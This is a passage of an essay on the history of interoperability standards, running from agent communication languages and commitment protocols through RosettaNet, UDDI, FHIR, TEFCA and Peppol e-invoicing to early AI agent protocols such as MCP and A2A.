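Precondition:     B_seller φ  ∧  ¬B_seller (Bif_buyer φ ∨ Uif_buyer φ)
Intended effect:  B_buyer φ
```

B stands for "believes". When it sends the message, the seller's agent must believe φ and must not believe that the buyer's agent already has a view on φ, even an uncertain one. The intended effect is that the buyer's agent comes to believe φ too. *Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) explains that an agent conforms to the standard if the precondition holds when it sends the message, whether or not the intended effect follows.

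Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that no outsider can check whether an agent believes what it says. Most programs have no list labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical lists may still behave differently because the rest of their code differs. Compliance then depends on how the designer describes the program, and they could establish it by adding a comment that the program is correct. If a seller's agent says that parts have shipped when they never left the warehouse, the buyer can prove that the message was false but not that the agent broke the standard.

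Singh's second complaint was that the rules forbid normal behaviour. An agent might say "so the price is €4.20" to close a negotiation, but FIPA's definition doesn't allow this, because the agent believes the other side already knows the price. The rules also assume that agents are sincere, which is a strange assumption for a bargaining language. Human institutions can hold people to their commitments without knowing what they privately think. For example, a winning bidder at an auction owes the money whatever they intended.

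KQML's designers had a similar problem when they later added formal definitions. Labrou and colleagues note that under their own definition of `tell`, an agent can't volunteer information. A seller's agent that learned of a delay could report it only if it knew that the buyer wanted to know. Labrou and colleagues suggest adding another performative, `proactive-tell`.

### Why dialects multiplied

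Labrou and colleagues reported in 1999 that, after eight years of experiments, different KQML implementations generally could not work together. No standards body had approved a fixed specification, and users could add their own performatives. Each project wrote its own software for composing messages and its own services for naming and finding agents. An agent could not register anywhere simply by sending a message. In spring 1998, they knew of no published, deployed system described as using FIPA's language.

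Later trials went better. FIPA held interoperability tests in Seoul in 1999 and London in 2001, and a European project called Agentcities then connected dozens of FIPA platforms over the internet. Independent teams could make their platforms exchange messages. But most of the services were demonstrations, so the trials are weak evidence about agents doing business.

Singh blamed the dialects on the languages' private notion of meaning, because every agent can end up with its own version of the language if a message means what its sender intends. Labrou and colleagues blamed a lack of motivation, since research groups gained nothing from connecting to one another. They also thought the debate about semantics had distracted people from registration and other basic services. Programmers followed their own intuitive reading of each performative anyway.

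Labrou and colleagues helped create KQML and had reason to defend it, but their explanation fits the evidence better. Groups that never try to connect to each other will not discover that they use `tell` differently. Singh's objection matters once strangers connect and one breaks a promise.

Part of FIPA's work survived in software. JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, includes ready-made code for the contract net, documented in JADE's *ContractNetInitiator*. The programmer writes the code that decides how to respond to proposals, and the toolkit keeps the messages in order.

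### Recording promises instead of beliefs

Singh proposed defining messages by the commitments they create. A commitment is a promise by one party, the debtor, to another, the creditor. Researchers write it as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. The seller's offer becomes C(seller, buyer, buyer promises to pay, 500 parts delivered by 12 March).

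*Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) sets out six operations on commitments and uses separate notations for conditional and unconditional promises. Later work combined these notations into the four-part form.

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The promise comes into force |
| Discharge | Debtor | The debtor has done what it promised |
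| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws, usually making another promise as compensation |
| Release | Creditor | The creditor lets the debtor off |
| Assign | Creditor | Somebody else becomes the creditor |
| Delegate | Debtor | Somebody else becomes the debtor |

The order for 500 parts needs three commitments: one for delivery, one for the late-delivery deduction and one for payment.

| Event | Effect on the commitments |
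|---|---|
| 2 February: the seller offers 500 parts at €4.20 by 12 March, less 1% for each day late | The seller creates the delivery and deduction commitments |
| 3 February: the buyer accepts | The buyer creates the payment commitment, and the seller now owes delivery unconditionally |
| 12 March: the day ends with no parts | The delivery commitment is still open after its deadline, which is a violation |
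| 18 March: the parts arrive | The seller owes a 6% deduction, and the buyer owes the reduced price |
| 20 March: the seller invoices €1,974 | The seller discharges the deduction commitment |
| 25 March: the seller sells the debt to a finance company | The seller assigns the payment commitment, so the buyer now owes the finance company |
| 10 April: the buyer passes the payment to its bank | The buyer delegates the payment commitment to the bank |
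| 11 April: the bank pays €1,974 | The bank discharges it |

The seller, knowing it would be late, could instead have cancelled the delivery commitment on 10 March and created a new one for 18 March at a lower price. The buyer could also have released the seller from the deduction to stay on good terms.

An auditor with the messages, the delivery record and the bank statement could check all of this without seeing either company's software. If the seller had invoiced the full €2,100, the deduction commitment would still be open, and the auditor would know which side had to correct it. Yolum and Singh define an exchange as complete when no unconditional commitment is open, and treat one still open at the end as evidence of a violation. Their 2002 definition does not include deadlines, so the promise has to state the date, or a delivery on 18 March would count the same as one on 12 March.

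Commitments also allow more freedom than a fixed script. Yolum and Singh use the example of NetBill, a protocol for selling goods online, in which the customer asks for a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, and the merchant delivers. A merchant who wants to send a trial copy of some software first would break the script. With commitments, the merchant can send the copy at any time, and doing so commits the merchant to supply a receipt if the customer pays. Yolum and Singh gave the rules to a planning program and had it search for ways to reach a point where the customer had the software and owed the money. It found the usual sequence of quote, acceptance and delivery, and a shorter one in which the customer accepts without a quote.

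The method also has gaps. Under the 2002 definition, delegating a promise replaces the debtor completely, so if the bank failed to pay, the buyer would owe nothing. Few sellers would agree to that, so a practical version would keep the buyer liable until the money arrived.

Agents can also disagree about which commitments exist. Suppose the seller withdraws its offer while the buyer's acceptance is on the way. The buyer then thinks they have a deal, but the seller doesn't. *Tosca* (2017) presents a method for generating message protocols that lead both agents to compatible conclusions about their commitments, without a central record. If the two companies dispute whether the parts reached the warehouse on 12 or 18 March, they still need evidence that both accept, such as a carrier's signed receipt.

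A record of a broken promise also does not get the buyer its €126. To get the money, the buyer needs a court, a deposit or the ability to take its business elsewhere. The formula also assumes that "seller" identifies a company that can be sued, and that the agent had authority to bind it. Companies using EDI covered these matters in signed trading partner agreements.

Commitment protocols address Singh's objection, but they have remained mostly a research topic. Businesses that wanted to automate their orders in those years used other methods.

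### RosettaNet writes one industry's processes

Computer and electronics companies founded RosettaNet in 1998 to standardise how they dealt with each other. It divided their dealings into Partner Interface Processes, each of which combines a business document with a "choreography", the order in which the two companies exchange messages (Cover Pages reprints RosettaNet's description). Microsoft's *RosettaNet PIPs* lists these processes by number. A buyer asks for a quote with 3A1, handles the purchase order with 3A4, gets updates on it through 3A6 and changes an existing order with 3A8. By 2002 RosettaNet had written more than 90 processes.

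RosettaNet standardised at the process layer, where the contract net had stopped early, by covering a single industry. Companies in that industry already bought chips and circuit boards from each other and knew what an order change involved. They put RosettaNet into production, and it added a conformance test for 3A4, one of its most widely implemented processes, according to InternetNews' *RosettaNet*.

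It did not get rid of the buyer's guide. Intel's *PIP 3A8 Version 1.0* (2004) takes 72 pages to explain to suppliers how to implement just the process for changing an order. A supplier that had connected to Intel therefore knew the general pattern for its next customer, but still had to read that customer's guide. This was much like X12, except that the shared part now included the order of the messages.

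### ebXML turns the technical agreement into a file

In 1999 OASIS, an industry standards consortium, and the United Nations body responsible for EDIFACT began a more general project, ebXML. A company in any industry could publish a Collaboration Protocol Profile, a file listing the business processes it supported, its role in each, and its transport and security settings. Two companies would compare their profiles and derive a Collaboration Protocol Agreement, a second file of settings both could use. Each would then load the agreement into its own software.

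Suppose the buyer can send signed orders over the web or by email, and the seller accepts them only over the web. Their agreement specifies the web, the signature method and the time allowed for a reply. It is the technical appendix of a trading partner agreement in a form that a program can read, and it could remove a lot of work for each new partner. It doesn't help if the two companies have no compatible options, and it doesn't settle the price or the deduction for lateness.

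Automatic negotiation of these agreements never caught on. A company that had already decided to trade with another could have its technicians fill in the file by hand, so it had much less reason to automate the process. ebXML's messaging specification did better. OASIS approved a third version in 2007, and engineers later narrowed it into a profile called AS4, which is still in use.

### The directory that closed

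Both FIPA and ebXML relied on programs being able to find partners. The most prominent attempt to help them do so was UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration), a standard for directories of web services, which are programs that other programs can call over the internet. IBM and Microsoft opened a free public directory in 2001, and SAP later ran a copy. eWeek's *Web Services Registry Open for Business* likened the directory to the yellow pages.

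The three companies closed the directory to new entries on 12 January 2006. OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition* reproduces their explanation that the directory's main purpose had been to prove that UDDI implementations could work together, and that with more than 50,000 entries it had done so. Tilkov (2005) called this "pure revisionist history" in *UDDI Public Cloud Discontinued*.

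The companies' claim of interoperability had some basis, since their separate implementations shared one set of entries for five years, but the entries were poor. Kim and Rosu, in *A Survey of Public Web Services*, checked the directory every week from August 2003 to January 2004. It listed about 1,200 web services, far fewer than its total entries, which could also describe businesses and offline services. About 67% of the web service registrations had no technical description that a program could retrieve, and about 16% of the remaining services were down. That left roughly 330 working services in a directory intended for worldwide use. The number with a usable description fell slightly during the study, while registrations rose.

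In Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), an employee compared the directory to a tragedy of the commons. Anyone could publish an entry, and nobody had the funding to check entries or remove dead ones. The standard continued in products that companies used for internal directories, where somebody had a reason to keep the entries accurate.

People still needed to find public services, but did so in other ways. By 2008, Al-Masri and Mahmoud's *Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web* described web search engines as a major new source of these services. Treiber and Dustdar's *Active Web Service Registries* proposed that each provider publish a news feed about its own services, so that a directory could collect current information from the providers themselves.

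### Too much specification, or too little demand?

The agent languages' problem was partly what they specified. They defined beliefs that nobody could check but not the registration service that every project needed, so each project had to build its own. Too much specification doesn't explain the problem well. Programmers mostly ignored FIPA's logic of belief, and KQML, which began with only an informal description of its meaning, did no better at interoperability. RosettaNet specified more about an actual purchase than either of them, and companies used it.

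Low demand explains more of the record. Research groups had little reason to connect their agents, whereas RosettaNet's members were already sending each other orders. UDDI was meant to help companies find new suppliers, but a company buying 500 machine parts will usually want to know more about an unfamiliar supplier than a free listing includes. Demand isn't fixed, however. As network-effects models predict, an agent language with few useful agents attracts few users, and the agents of the 1990s were not very useful.

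One reason was that software could not interpret content unless its vocabulary had been agreed in advance. An agent that received a message that used an unfamiliar ontology could reply `not-understood` and do little else. A program could retrieve a service's description from UDDI, but a programmer usually had to read it and write the code to use the service. RosettaNet avoided this problem by fixing the vocabulary. All software of the period had the same weakness, so these cases can't separate its effect from that of low demand.

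Language models have much less trouble than earlier programs interpreting messages whose content isn't fixed in advance. If interpretation was the main obstacle, agents from companies with no prior relationship should begin to do business directly. Most of their trade will stay among companies that already know each other if the main obstacle was lack of demand. Singh's objection applies in either case, because it is no easier to establish what a language model believes than what a program believed in 1998. A buyer whose parts arrive late will still need a record of what the seller promised.

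## 2008 to 2026: Small standards backed by law in health records and invoices

Few users of the agent languages and web-service directories of the 1990s and early 2000s had a strong reason to connect to strangers. From 2008, governments gave users such a reason in two fields. The United States paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and later penalised companies that blocked the exchange of those records. European governments required public bodies, and then many businesses, to use electronic invoices.

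The American programme began with the HITECH Act of 2009, which provided over $30 billion for electronic records, according to *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*. The hospitals' trade association reported that the share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic record rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015 (AHA, 2016). To earn later payments, hospitals and doctors needed a certified system that could produce patient summaries in Consolidated CDA (C-CDA), a set of templates built on the HL7 version 3 document format. They also had to send such summaries for 10% of the patients they passed on to other providers.

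### What the certified systems produced

In *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?* (2014), D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues tested these documents just before hospitals began exchanging them in large numbers. They invited 107 organisations, and 44 responded. The final sample had 91 documents from 21 applications, 17 of which had government certification. All the patients were fictional.

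A program could open and extract data from all 91 documents, so the format worked. Two reviewers then checked one document from each application by hand in seven areas, including medications, allergies and test results. They counted a repeated problem only once per area in each document and recorded 615 problems, or about 29 per document.

| Kind of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional data included by some and left out by others | 161 | Only one document gave the method for a measurement, such as whether the patient was sitting |
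| Wrong or missing codes | 142 | The code for penicillin beside the word "codeine" |
| Data in the wrong place or structure | 110 | A vaccine listed among the test results |
| Incorrect data | 97 | A dose of "40 mg" where the drug code already specified the tablet, so the dose should have been 1 |
| The same fact expressed in different ways | 52 | "Every day" written in hours in one document and in days in another |
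| Faulty links between coded data and text | 45 | A cough recorded as an allergic reaction, with no link to aspirin as the cause |
| Other | 8 | |

The 615 include both errors and differences that the standard allowed, which can cause a receiving program just as much trouble. The documents contained twelve ways of writing a telephone number, for example, because the standard didn't specify one.

Certification had not caught most of this. The official test program found no errors in documents from ten of the 21 applications, and most of the worst results came from uncertified applications. But a second program, which checked content such as drug codes and units, gave an average score of 63%. An application's result on one test did not predict its result on the other. Several vendors told D'Amore and colleagues that they had focused on passing the official test. Almost all of them complained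 that they had too few examples to copy.

The sample is limited because vendors volunteered their own documents and used invented patients. D'Amore and colleagues expected real records to be worse. They recommended more published examples, fewer options and a check on codes during certification. They also wanted receiving software to tolerate more variation. Thomson and Schinazi later criticised this old internet rule for letting faults become permanent.

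### FHIR starts with less

By then HL7 was developing a simpler standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). Grahame Grieve, the HL7 contributor who had called version 3 a failure, drafted it in 2011.

A resource is a small record of one kind of thing, such as a patient, a prescription or a test result. Jane Smith's potassium result, which version 2 could express in several incompatible ways, looks like this in a simplified form of FHIR:

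```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "status": "final",
  "category": "laboratory",
  "code": { "system": "LOINC", "code": "2823-3", "text": "Potassium" },
  "subject": "Patient/4711",
  "effectiveDateTime": "2011-03-01T09:15",
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 5.9, "unit": "mmol/L" },
  "note": "Sample hemolyzed"
}
```

Each resource has its own web address, and a program fetches it with the same kind of request a browser uses to fetch a page. The request `GET /Patient/4711` returns Jane Smith's details, and `GET /Observation?patient=4711&code=2823-3` returns all her potassium results. A server also publishes a list of the resources and searches it supports. A programmer who has built websites can learn this quickly, whereas version 3 needed specialists.

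As a rule of thumb, HL7 kept FHIR's resources small by putting a data element in the core only if about 80% of systems already handled it, and leaving everything else to extensions. Version 2 had let each site add what it liked, and version 3's committees had tried to model everything in advance. A FHIR extension has to include the address of its definition, so a programmer can look up an unfamiliar one, which was often impossible with version 2's Z-segments.

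In FHIR, a program may skip an extension it doesn't recognise. Additions that change the meaning of the rest of the record have a separate type, the modifier extension. A receiver that doesn't understand a modifier extension must not process the record as if the extension weren't there. This is safer, but receivers will refuse some records.

### How a profile narrows a resource

FHIR's core leaves almost everything about a test result optional. US Core, the American profile, specifies some of what the core leaves open. It covers the United States Core Data for Interoperability, a list of data that the government wants every certified system to share.

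| Part of the result | FHIR's core | US Core's laboratory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Status, such as "final" | Required | Required |
| Category | Optional | Required, and must include "laboratory" |
| Which test | Required, in any code or in words | Required, with a LOINC code if a suitable one exists |
| Whose result | Optional | Required, and must be a patient |
| When the laboratory took the sample | Optional | The system must be able to supply it |
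| Value | Optional | The system must be able to supply it, with standard units for numbers, or give a reason why it is missing |
| Notes | Optional | Optional |

This settles one of the two problems with Jane Smith's result. A clinic's software no longer has to work out that "K" in one message and "2823-3" in another both mean potassium. But the profile still allows text values, so a laboratory could send "5.9, hemolyzed", which the software still couldn't compare with earlier results. The warning about burst red cells could go in a note, in a separate record about the blood sample, or in an extension, and a program that checks only one of these places could miss it.

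Apps also need permission to read records. Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital created the SMART standard for this, so that one app could work with any record system, as *The Power of Patient Engagement With Electronic Health Records as Research Participants* explains. Some of the researchers behind SMART also ran the document tests with D'Amore.

Suppose Jane Smith wants to use an app that charts her potassium. The app sends her to her clinic's own login page and asks for permission to read only her test results. She logs in there, so the app never learns her password, and agrees to the request. The clinic's server then gives the app a token, a string of characters that works like a temporary pass, which the app attaches to each request until the token expires. SMART limits what the app can read, but not what the app's owner does with the data afterwards.

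### What the law added

A hospital or software company can follow a standard perfectly and still refuse to send data. Health record vendors had a commercial reason to refuse, as Katz and Shapiro's model predicts for firms with large networks, because customers who can't take their data elsewhere are less likely to leave.

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act banned "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. A vendor may be breaking the law if it charges a competitor an exorbitant fee for a connection, and so may a hospital if it withholds results it could easily send. The rules allow exceptions, for example to protect privacy or security. Vendors and exchange networks risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. Vendors can also lose their certification, according to Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*.

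The Act also required certified systems to have an interface that outside software could use "without special effort". In 2020 the health department's technology office, ONC, specified that this interface must use FHIR release 4, US Core and SMART. Vendors had until the end of 2022 to provide it. ONC also supplied a free test program, Inferno, which sends requests to a vendor's server and checks the replies. This is a better test than the one for C-CDA because it tests a working interface and checks more of the content. But it is still a conformance test, so a vendor can pass with well-filled test records even if a hospital's real records have gaps.

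It is hard to know how much information blocking has stopped. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports ONC's finding that fewer companies may be doing it, though some may do so frequently. That evidence comes from the organisations that pass records between providers, which are well placed to notice blocking but can't always tell a deliberate obstacle from a technical one.

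### Where FHIR interfaces still differ

Once an app works with one vendor's FHIR interface, connecting it to another's usually takes less work, but often still takes some. In US Core, "must support" means that a system has to send an item if it has the data, so a hospital that never recorded when the laboratory took a sample can leave the time out. US Core also requires systems to support only certain searches, so an app that needs every potassium result above 5.5 may have to download all the potassium results and filter them itself.

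The certified interface is also mainly for reading data. Apps that add results to a record or place orders often depend on features that differ between vendors. Developers may have to register an app separately with each vendor, and sometimes with each hospital, before a patient can use it. *Success and Challenges Querying OMOP-transformed EHR Data from Different Healthcare Organizations* cautions that capturing the required data is only a first step, because other providers must also be able to find and read it.

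Before the FHIR requirement, AONL (2018), an association of nurse leaders, reported that nearly six in ten hospitals had difficulty exchanging information across different vendors' systems, up from five in ten in 2016. Exchange may have become harder, or hospitals may have noticed the problems more. Part of the rise may also reflect more hospitals trying to exchange information.

In *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, a more recent national survey, fewer than a third of doctors said they often got outside information automatically in their record system. Many of those who did said it was hard to find or use. The survey covered exchange in general, so it doesn't show whether the problems came from FHIR interfaces, C-CDA documents or screens that make information hard to find. Hospitals can use language models to convert untidy records into FHIR, but the models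 can't supply a sampling time that nobody recorded.

### A national network with one contract

FHIR alone doesn't let a clinic find out where Jane Smith's earlier records are, or let the hospital that holds them determine whether to trust the clinic's request. The Cures Act therefore also required the health department to support a common agreement among the networks that carry health records. The resulting system, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), opened in December 2023.

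ASTP/ONC's *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access* (2026) describes TEFCA as a network of networks. Eleven approved networks connect directly to each other. Each connects its own members, such as hospital groups, which can connect smaller organisations. All members accept the same terms, so a clinic needs one connection and one contract to reach members of all eleven networks.

Every request carries a code for its purpose, such as treatment, payment or public health, which determines whether the other side has to answer. The Sequoia Project's *RCE Monthly Information Call* (2026), a presentation by the non-profit that coordinates the network, explains that members don't have to answer requests for health care operations, public health or government benefits, or requests that use one of the codes for treatment. Organisations that want to exchange records for these purposes make their own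 arrangements with each partner. TEFCA has therefore solved much of the connection problem for everybody, but requires replies for only some purposes.

TEFCA also has a directory of its members' systems, and its eleven networks are responsible for keeping it accurate. Under a rule that took effect in September 2026, each network must link its entries to the federal tax number of the organisation behind them, except for tribal and government agencies that have none. It must correct a wrong number within ten business days of learning of the error. IBM and Microsoft's public directory of web services had no such rule.

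The purpose code has a weakness similar to one Singh saw in the agent languages. A receiver can check that a request contains the code for treatment, but not that the sender is actually treating the patient. According to headlines in Healthcare Dive, Epic, a large record vendor, sued a health information network over alleged misuse of records, and in a court case involving Epic, a company called GuardDog Telehealth admitted improper record sharing. In June 2026 HHS announced a new contract to check whether TEFCA's members follow its rules, which would have been necessary even with a better message format.

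### Sent, available and used

TEFCA's members exchanged 10,378,545 documents in 2024 and 464,291,021 in 2025, according to *TEFCA from A-Z* (Barber, Dickerson and colleagues, 2026). The Sequoia Project reported that the total since the opening had reached 1.5 billion by August 2026, with 23,000 organisations taking part. In November the Department of Veterans Affairs and the military health system joined. *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care* (Pennic, 2026) describes them as part of a network of over 110,000 clinical sites.

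HHS said in June that the total had grown from 10 million to over 1 billion in less than a year. But its technology office, ASTP/ONC (2026), had earlier dated the 10 million figure to January 2025, so the growth took about 17 months, which is still fast.

TEFCA's total includes some records that doctors were already exchanging over an older network, Carequality. Epic announced in 2024 that it would move its customers from Carequality to TEFCA by the end of 2025. The total also counts every document shared, whether or not anyone opened it. TEFCA supports FHIR, but its members mostly exchange documents, so its rapid growth is largely a success for the older document format, with all its faults, running over a network with common rules.

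Hospital surveys give a better idea of what happens to the records. ASTP/ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026) has the newest official figures, which count hospitals that do each of these things at least sometimes.

| Share of hospitals that electronically | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send records to outside providers | 78% | 89% | 92% | 96% |
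| Receive them | 56% | 78% | 87% | 93% |
| Search for them | 48% | 65% | 84% | 94% |
| Integrate them into their own system | 40% | 62% | 78% | 79% |
| Do all four | 23% | 46% | 70% | 76% |

Sending, receiving and searching all rose after 2023, but integration barely changed. Integration is the step where the receiving software has to use the content, so it depends most on codes and meanings.

In 2023, 84% of hospitals often sent records and 71% routinely had the outside information their clinicians needed, but only 42% said their clinicians often used it, according to ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals* (2024). Another 26% said clinicians sometimes used it, and 32% said rarely or never. Hospitals, rather than the clinicians themselves, gave these answers. Low use also isn't always a failure, since a patient with a broken wrist may have no useful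 outside records.

Still, integration appears to matter. Among hospitals that routinely sent, received, searched for and integrated records, 70% said clinicians often used outside information, compared with 26% of hospitals that did all four only sometimes. The first group also had more large hospitals and members of hospital chains, which can afford better software and training, so integration probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

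### Europe agrees on what an invoice means

Invoices are easier to standardise than medical records because businesses already roughly agree on what an invoice should contain, and tax law requires much of it. But European countries had their own electronic formats, so a supplier that sold to public bodies in five countries might need five different formats.

A 2014 European Union directive required public bodies to accept electronic invoices in a common standard, which the European standards body CEN published in 2017 as EN 16931. The standard first defines the meaning of about 160 items that an invoice can contain and gives each a number, then specifies how to write them in two existing file formats. A public body must accept both formats, so a supplier can use whichever its software supports.

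Here is part of the seller's invoice for the 500 parts that arrived six days late, assuming the two companies are in different EU countries.

| Item in EN 16931 | Content |
|---|---|
| BT-13, purchase order reference | 7001 |
| BT-72, actual delivery date | 18 March 2027 |
| BT-129 and BT-130, quantity and unit | 500, with the code for pieces |
| BT-146, item net price | €4.20, always without VAT |
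| BT-92, allowance on the whole invoice | €126.00 |
| BT-97, reason for the allowance | Six days late at 1% a day |
| BT-109, total without VAT | €1,974.00 |
| BT-118, VAT category | K, a sale between EU countries |
| BT-115, amount due | €1,974.00 |

This clears up several ambiguities in the original order. The unit has a code, the price excludes tax by definition, and the late-delivery deduction has its own place. Free test files check the arithmetic, so software will reject an invoice if €2,100 minus €126 doesn't equal the stated total.

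The same software would accept an invoice for the full €2,100. EN 16931 defines an allowance, but checking an invoice against the standard can't show that the seller owed one. The buyer's system has to compare the invoice with the agreed terms, or someone has to remember them.

Countries and industries can write profiles of EN 16931, which may only tighten its rules. Germany's profile, XRechnung, requires a reference that is optional in the core standard. German public bodies use this reference to route the invoice to the right office. Any system that supports the full core can therefore read a German invoice, but a foreign supplier that follows the core and omits the reference may have its invoice refused in Germany. A sender must get the receiver's agreement before using an extension, which adds items to the core.

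### Four corners

EN 16931 doesn't cover how to send an invoice. Many companies send invoices over Peppol, a network that began in 2008 as a project funded by the European Commission and several governments. A non-profit association, OpenPeppol, took it over in 2012.

Peppol calls its design the four-corner model. The seller and buyer are two of the corners, and the other two are their access points, which are companies that send and receive documents for them. An invoice takes the following route:

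1. The seller's accounting software passes the invoice to the seller's access point, which converts it to Peppol's format if necessary.
2. The access point looks up the buyer's identifier, often a company registration or VAT number, to find out which documents the buyer accepts and which access point serves it.
3. It signs and encrypts the invoice and sends it to the buyer's access point over AS4, the messaging profile that came out of ebXML.
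4. The buyer's access point checks the sender's digital certificate, returns a receipt and delivers the invoice to the buyer's software.

An access point is an adapter that a company rents. The seller connects once, to a provider of its choice, and can reach any buyer on the network that accepts the document. If the seller changes providers, its partners don't need to do anything, because the next lookup will return the new address.

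The value-added networks of the 1980s and 1990s did a similar job for EDI, but some refused to connect to others. Peppol's access points can't refuse. Each has to pass tests and sign a standard agreement before it gets the certificate that other access points will trust, and it can lose the certificate if it breaks the rules. Access points don't need contracts with each other to exchange messages, and neither do their customers.

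The lookup service also avoids the problem that ruined the public web-service directory. Access points use it for every delivery, so a wrong entry soon stops an invoice from arriving, and the affected company can complain to the provider it pays.

### Where the law stops

The 2014 directive only required public bodies to receive standard invoices. Each country could decide whether suppliers had to send them, and how. These choices have produced quite different results.

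Belgium went furthest with Peppol. Since January 2026 it has required most businesses to send each other structured electronic invoices, with Peppol as the default route, which brought in roughly a million companies. Germany has required businesses to be able to receive EN 16931 invoices since January 2025, but it doesn't prescribe a network, so they can receive them at an ordinary email address. Italy made electronic invoices compulsory between businesses in 2019, before most of Europe, using its own format and a central government platform. Almost all Italian businesses can therefore exchange invoices with each other, but a foreign company that already uses Peppol may need an extra adapter to exchange invoices with them.

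Outside Europe, public bodies in Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Malaysia have adopted Peppol. These countries' tax rules differ from Europe's, so OpenPeppol wrote an international version of the invoice with a shared part and national additions. Companies in these countries use the same network and mostly the same terms, but their invoices differ slightly.

Where joining is voluntary, growth has been slower. Australia required its federal agencies to be able to receive Peppol invoices by July 2022 but didn't require businesses to send them, and many still email PDFs. Singapore launched its network in 2019 as a voluntary system and began phasing in a legal requirement for some companies in November 2025. In the United States, a group of companies has built a network with the same four-corner design, but no law requires anyone to use it. Large American companies can already exchange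 X12 invoices, so they have less to gain from the network than companies moving from paper.

Norway is a partial exception. Private companies there widely adopted electronic invoices before any law required them to, though the state had already demanded them from its own suppliers. A company that had bought the software to invoice a ministry could use it to invoice other customers at little extra cost, much as Walmart's suppliers could use AS2 with other retailers.

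### How much credit the small core deserves

FHIR was adopted in good part because its core was small. Certification rules from 2015 required vendors to offer an interface for apps but didn't specify a standard, and the largest vendors chose FHIR before the government made it compulsory. Apple also used it in 2018 to let patients download records to their phones. The law created the demand for an interface, but it doesn't explain the choice of FHIR. FHIR was easy to implement and covered data that the vendors already had.

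C-CDA, a larger standard with many options, was also backed by law. Vendors produced C-CDA documents and hospitals sent them because payments depended on it, but the content was inconsistent. The comparison with FHIR isn't entirely fair, since the FHIR requirement came later, with a tighter profile and a better test. The requirement, profile and test took effect together, so nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributed.

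In the United States, nursing homes and most mental health providers couldn't claim the subsidies for electronic records. ONC found that in 2023, 42% of hospitals sent patient summaries to most or all of the outside hospitals they dealt with, and 38% did so for outside clinics. Only about one in six did so for long-term care providers, and about the same share did for mental health providers, although the same standards were available to everyone. These providers also tend to have less money and fewer technical staff, so the subsidies may account for only part of the gap.

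Bond, Schoeneck & King's *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny of Health Information Sharing* notes that TEFCA is legally voluntary, though states and insurers can require members to join. The separate ban on information blocking carries penalties. Legal pressure therefore contributed to some of TEFCA's growth, but much also came from the common contract and Epic's decision to move its customers.

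The law probably accounts for most of Peppol's volume. The common invoice and the access points made it cheap for companies to comply, and allowed a Belgian law to bring in a million businesses without each having to test connections with its customers. Italy achieved broad use without either by requiring everyone to use one platform. The shared core and contract also let companies exchange invoices across borders, which a national law can't provide.

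Both fields do well at connecting organizations that have never dealt with each other, at least compared with EDI and HL7 version 2. On its first day, a new Peppol user can invoice a company it has no history with. Both fields do less well at moving to new versions. The American rules that got everyone onto release 4 of FHIR also made it harder to leave. HL7 published release 5 in 2023, but the rules named release 4, so vendors had little reason to move.

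Governments have also taken a long time to require these standards. The Cures Act passed in 2016, but certified systems did not have to offer FHIR until the end of 2022. EU law will require EN 16931 invoices for sales between businesses in different member countries from July 2030. Countries with older national systems, such as Italy, have until 2035 to make those systems comply, 27 years after Peppol began.

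## 2024 to 2025: The first protocols for AI agents

No law requires anyone to use a protocol for AI agents, and the first ones appeared much faster than FHIR or Europe's invoice standard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. IBM released its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April. By the end of August, IBM had agreed to merge its protocol into Google's.

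### MCP connects an agent to its tools

Before MCP, developers often wrote a separate connector between each AI application and each database or service it used. With a shared protocol, each application, database or service needs only one.

Suppose the buyer's agent needs to check how many AB-500 parts are in stock before it orders more. The buyer's company runs an MCP server, a small program that provides access to its stock database. The agent's application contains an MCP client, which requests a list of the server's tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies its inputs. The language model reads the list and requests a call to `check_stock` with the part number AB-500. The client sends this call to the server, which looks up the quantity and returns it. The messages use JSON-RPC, an existing format for calling a function on another computer.

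An MCP server can also offer resources, such as files for the model to read, and prompts, which are reusable templates. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a laboratory equipment protocol, describes MCP as a hub with spokes. The model can use every tool, but two servers can't talk to each other, and someone has to configure which servers the application may use. MCP therefore made it easier for the buyer to connect its agent to its own systems, but it was not designed to help that agent find a seller or do business with the seller's agent.

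### Four projects for connecting agents to each other

IBM wrote its ACP for BeeAI, an open-source platform for running agents. Programs could call agents with ordinary web requests, and messages used MIME, the format email uses for attachments. Programs could also discover agents without an internet connection, which matters on isolated company networks.

Google built A2A around the task, a piece of work that one agent gives another and can check on later. The first version of A2A used JSON-RPC, as MCP does.

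The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is an open-source project for agents that meet on the open internet. Each agent has a decentralised identifier that leads to a file containing its public key, and it signs its requests with the matching private key. A seller can then recognise the same buyer each time without giving it an account. A2A relies on ordinary web logins, so a new buyer usually has to get credentials outside the protocol before it can send a message. ANP comes closer to letting strangers connect, although a valid signature doesn't show that the buyer can pay. ANP also describes agents in JSON-LD, a format that links words to published definitions, much as FIPA's messages named an ontology.

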